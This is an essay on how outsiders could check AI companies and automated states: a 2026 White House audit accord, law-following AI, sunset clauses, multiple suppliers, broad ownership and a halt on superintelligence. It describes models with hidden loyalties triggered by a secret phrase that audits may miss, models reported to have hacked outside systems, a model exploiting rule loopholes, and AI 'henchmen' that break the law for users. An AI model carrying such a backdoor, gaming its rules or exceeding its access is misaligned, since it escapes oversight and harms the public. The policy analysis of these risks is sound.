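An owner who reads her agent's instructions keeps some control over it. Her customers, competitors and government can't read them. An AI-run company or an automated state would mainly weaken outsiders like these. Researchers, lawyers and governments have proposed ways to give outsiders some of the four abilities. Every proposal needs someone to enforce it, and the enforcer gains power too.

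### Seeing what companies build

The United States already has one such arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company that builds the most advanced models should have four layers of checks:

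1. Controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, they also promised minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to hold the directors' meeting by then. The pledges are still voluntary. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing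 their work.

Trump called the AI accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. The auditors answer to the company's board rather than to any public authority. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who are meant to check him. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still decide how far their own oversight extends.

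Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who may audit or what makes an auditor independent. An audit firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to leave the worst risks out of its report. Another auditor warns in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that careless auditors can undercut careful ones. Desai's firm sells these audits, so she may gain from stricter rules, but her concern has precedent. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors.

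The best argument for the accord is that companies could start on it within months, while a law might take years and require tests that were out of date by the time it passed. The accord also leaves room for a law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "a start" and that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu adds that, on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee of directors that received such warnings might have acted on them. Directors of a Delaware company can be personally liable for knowingly ignoring serious warnings, so they have a reason to respond to a written report.

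The risks named in the accord include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter other systems in unintended ways. Forethought also wants audits for hidden loyalties, which tests of the finished model may not find. Suppose a model acts on its hidden loyalty only when it reads a secret five-word phrase. With 10,000 common words, there are 10²⁰ possible phrases, too many for an auditor to try. She would have a better chance if she could read the training data and a reliable record of everyone who had changed the training. She would probably need legal powers to get them, because a company with something to hide would be the least willing to give her access.

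Cotra proposes requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. If AI research ran ten times as fast as it does today, a company that kept each model to itself for five months would leave its customers behind by about four years of progress at today's pace. If it had to sell each model within a month of first using it, they would be behind by at most ten months of such progress. Forethought similarly wants developers to share their best systems with several parties. A parliament and the courts might then use the same model as the president's office.

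Some models are too dangerous to sell to everyone, since criminals could use them to hack hospitals, for example. A law could limit sales to approved buyers, but someone would have to decide which buyers to approve. The company could also charge an absurdly high price, run a million copies of the model while a newspaper can afford ten, or hide the model. Cotra says a third party would have to verify that companies complied. An inspector could look for chips whose use the company couldn't explain.

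### Refusing illegal orders

Cotra also proposes that companies train their models to obey the law over the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them otherwise. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues made a detailed case for this idea in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They call an agent that would break the law for its user an "AI henchman". A human henchman might fear prison, have a conscience or talk to the police, but an AI agent may do none of these.

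O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to be loyal to their users only within the law, at least in high-stakes work such as government. They argue that rules no longer need to be translated into computer code, as earlier legal scholars had imagined doing for a few of them, because language models can read and reason about laws as people write them. They propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, and that a legislature could forbid the government to use agents that fail tests of obedience to the law.

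Designing AI to follow the law would settle whether the robot army in Forethought's scenario obeys the law or the head of state. But this works only if the law protects people. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The police had already arrested many opposition deputies, so a law-following army would have had to judge whether the vote was valid. If it deferred to the courts, a ruler could take control of them first.

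Law-following AI would also do little about an economy run for a single measure. The model that Liu and colleagues trained found loopholes while staying within the rules as written, and a company could do great harm the same way. Some orders also can't wait for a judge to rule on them. When the law is unclear, an agent that always refuses would be useless in an emergency, but one that always obeys would let a clever ruler exploit the uncertainty.

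Communities could also refuse to let AI make certain decisions. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) suggests that local people should be able to veto an AI system after an assessment of its effects, much as some communities can block a building project. It also considers banning AI from decisions such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. Such a ban is hard to enforce, because a judge with 60 cases a day may sign whatever sentence the software recommends, and the record will still show a human decision.

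### Reversing a mistake

In 2020, after cancelling school exams because of the pandemic, the British government used an algorithm to set the A-level grades that decide university places. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe how it marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools, and how public anger forced the government to abandon it and use teachers' assessments. The government could switch within a few days because teachers had already made those assessments. If schools had left all grading to software for thirty years, the government would have had no teachers' assessments to use instead.

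A welfare algorithm was harder to undo. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues report that it wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims in Britain as possible fraud. Claimants had no real way to contest this, because the staff they dealt with also relied on the algorithm. The government paused parts of the system after criticism. The claimants were scattered and had no competing figure to cite, whereas pupils had learned their grades on the same day and could compare them with their teachers' predictions.

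Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose two protections that could help. The first is that a person must be able to override the AI in high-stakes areas. The second is a sunset clause, under which an AI system's authority to make decisions would expire after a set time unless legislators renewed it. A tax office's audit software, for example, might need its authority renewed every five years.

Sunset clauses often fail because renewal becomes routine. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents kept renewing it for more than 45 years. A stricter clause could require the tax office to run for one week a year with the software switched off, and deny renewal if it couldn't. The office would have to keep paying people who knew how to do the work, an expense that automation was supposed to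 remove. Liability for damages can also make a company more careful with irreversible decisions, but only if it has enough money to lose.

### Replacing the supplier, the owner or the aim

Forethought wants governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Suppose each supplier's model has a 5% chance of a hidden loyalty. An army that buys all its robots from one supplier has a 5% chance that all of them are disloyal. If it buys a third from each of three suppliers, the chance that two or more of the models are disloyal is 0.7%, but the chance that at least one is rises to 14%. So the army is safer only if the loyal robots could stop a disloyal third. The suppliers must also be independent. If all three trained their models on the output of the same older model, the new models could all have inherited the same fault.

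The Future of Life Institute, or FLI (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, asked the White House to require off-switches and enforce competition law against AI companies. An off-switch is of little use to a government that can't function without the system. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues therefore propose that public bodies build their own AI, so that a state could drop a company without losing the service. However, a ruler can more easily control a system the government already owns.

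People could also own the companies. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, to build a fund for all adult citizens. A fund that received 2.5% of other shareholders' shares each year and kept them would own 22% of a company after ten years and more than half after 28. Citizens would then have an income that didn't depend on work and the power to dismiss the management.

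Whether broad ownership gives people control of the companies depends largely on who votes the shares. If a minister does, the government controls the companies. If citizens hold the shares themselves, they may sell them. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold theirs cheaply to people who ended up controlling the factories. A national fund would also give no shares or votes to foreigners, such as a Kenyan who lost her job to an American company's AI.

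The economist Maximilian Kasy argues that the people an AI system affects should choose what it maximises. In *The Means of Prediction* (2025), he describes the main conflict over AI as one between people, because somebody chooses each system's objective, usually whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy. For a tutoring system, teachers, parents and pupils might decide how much to value test scores against understanding and free time.

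German law offers a partial model. It requires companies with more than 2,000 employees to give workers' representatives half the seats on their supervisory boards. A company with no workers would have to offer those seats to customers or neighbours instead. Kasy's idea is the most direct remedy in this section for an economy run for a single measure, because it lets people change the measure when it stops serving them. But they could still choose a bad measure, and any list of measures leaves something out. They would also need a way to tell whether the AI was pursuing the measure they chose. A company whose customers voted for slower growth could also lose business to a competitor that let nobody vote.

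### Several companies or one overseer?

If several companies have equally good AI, each can expose the others' cheating and none can use its AI to coerce a government. But as Cotra points out, a closer race also leaves less time to make AI safe, and keeping companies level is difficult. A company with a six-month lead can spend five months testing a model and still release it first, while one with a two-week lead has only days. Having more developers also raises the chance of an accident. If each has an independent 2% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one of ten does so is about 18%.

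A public overseer could remove the pressure to race by requiring the same tests of every company, so that none lost business by being careful. But it would also know about every new model and could delay any of them, which is a great deal of power. The US government's unpublished framework for reviewing models already raises this problem. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that critics feared the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A president could also use the fear of a coup as an excuse to put his own allies in charge of an AI company, by claiming to stop it from seizing power.

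Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn that dividing power too much can start a race to lower standards, and that too much central control creates a single point of failure. They try to avoid both dangers by borrowing from the US constitution. They treat powerful AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside people, the state and businesses, and want institutions in which none of the four has final authority in every area. Competing developers and local vetoes would spread power out. Central bodies, including an independent overseer able to compel companies to hand over evidence, would handle catastrophic risks.

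They also accept that power may temporarily need to be more centralised when AI advances quickly. This is the riskiest part of the plan, because a rapid advance is when exclusive control of AI would be most valuable to a ruler, and the Iran emergency shows how long temporary powers can last.

A country could reduce the danger by dividing oversight among several bodies. Inspectors could examine every model but have no power to ban one. A separate agency could block a release for 30 days but would need a court's approval to block it for longer. Legislators from all the main parties could read the inspectors' reports. These bodies would not be independent if the same people appointed them or if they all relied on one company's AI.

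Splitting the job also adds delay. If AI has made research ten times as fast, a company can make as much progress during a 30-day delay as it would in ten months today, unless it must also stop its internal research. Even so, checks on the overseer matter at least as much as checks on companies, since nonplus rates heads of government as the greater danger.

### Not building superintelligence

Nate Sharpe, one of Cotra's readers, asked whether it would be better to avoid these trade-offs by stopping AI from matching people at AI research. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that a newer campaign, Team Human, demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

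The case for halting the development of superintelligence is that every other remedy requires people to control something that may far outthink them. An auditor can miss what a superintelligence hides, and if building one is a mistake, people may be unable to reverse it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whether a company or a government built it.

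A treaty could limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Training the most advanced models takes huge data centres full of chips that very few companies can make, so inspectors would know where to look. The United States and China would have to do most of the enforcing because the leading developers are based there.

Such a limit would weaken over time. Suppose it allowed a hundredth of the computing power that superintelligence would need today. If that requirement keeps falling by about two-thirds a year, the limit would stop working in a little over four years. Governments could tighten it every year or restrict research that reduces the computing power needed for training, but restricting research would mean policing ideas as well as data centres.

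Other critics worry that a country, possibly an autocracy, could take the lead by secretly carrying on during a halt. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trying to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands concentrates power and makes society more fragile. They would rather make institutions better able to withstand accidents and misuse. A long halt could also delay new medicines, and somebody would have to decide when to end it.

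Supporters of a halt can answer that an imperfect treaty may still slow AI development. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. AI would be harder to restrain, because companies can make far more money from a better model than anyone could from a bomb. But several extra years could be enough to find out whether audits detect hidden loyalties and whether models can reliably refuse illegal orders.

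Even a successful halt would leave some dangers in place. A ministry that uses software well short of superintelligence for its tax audits could still become unable to check them once its experienced officials have retired.
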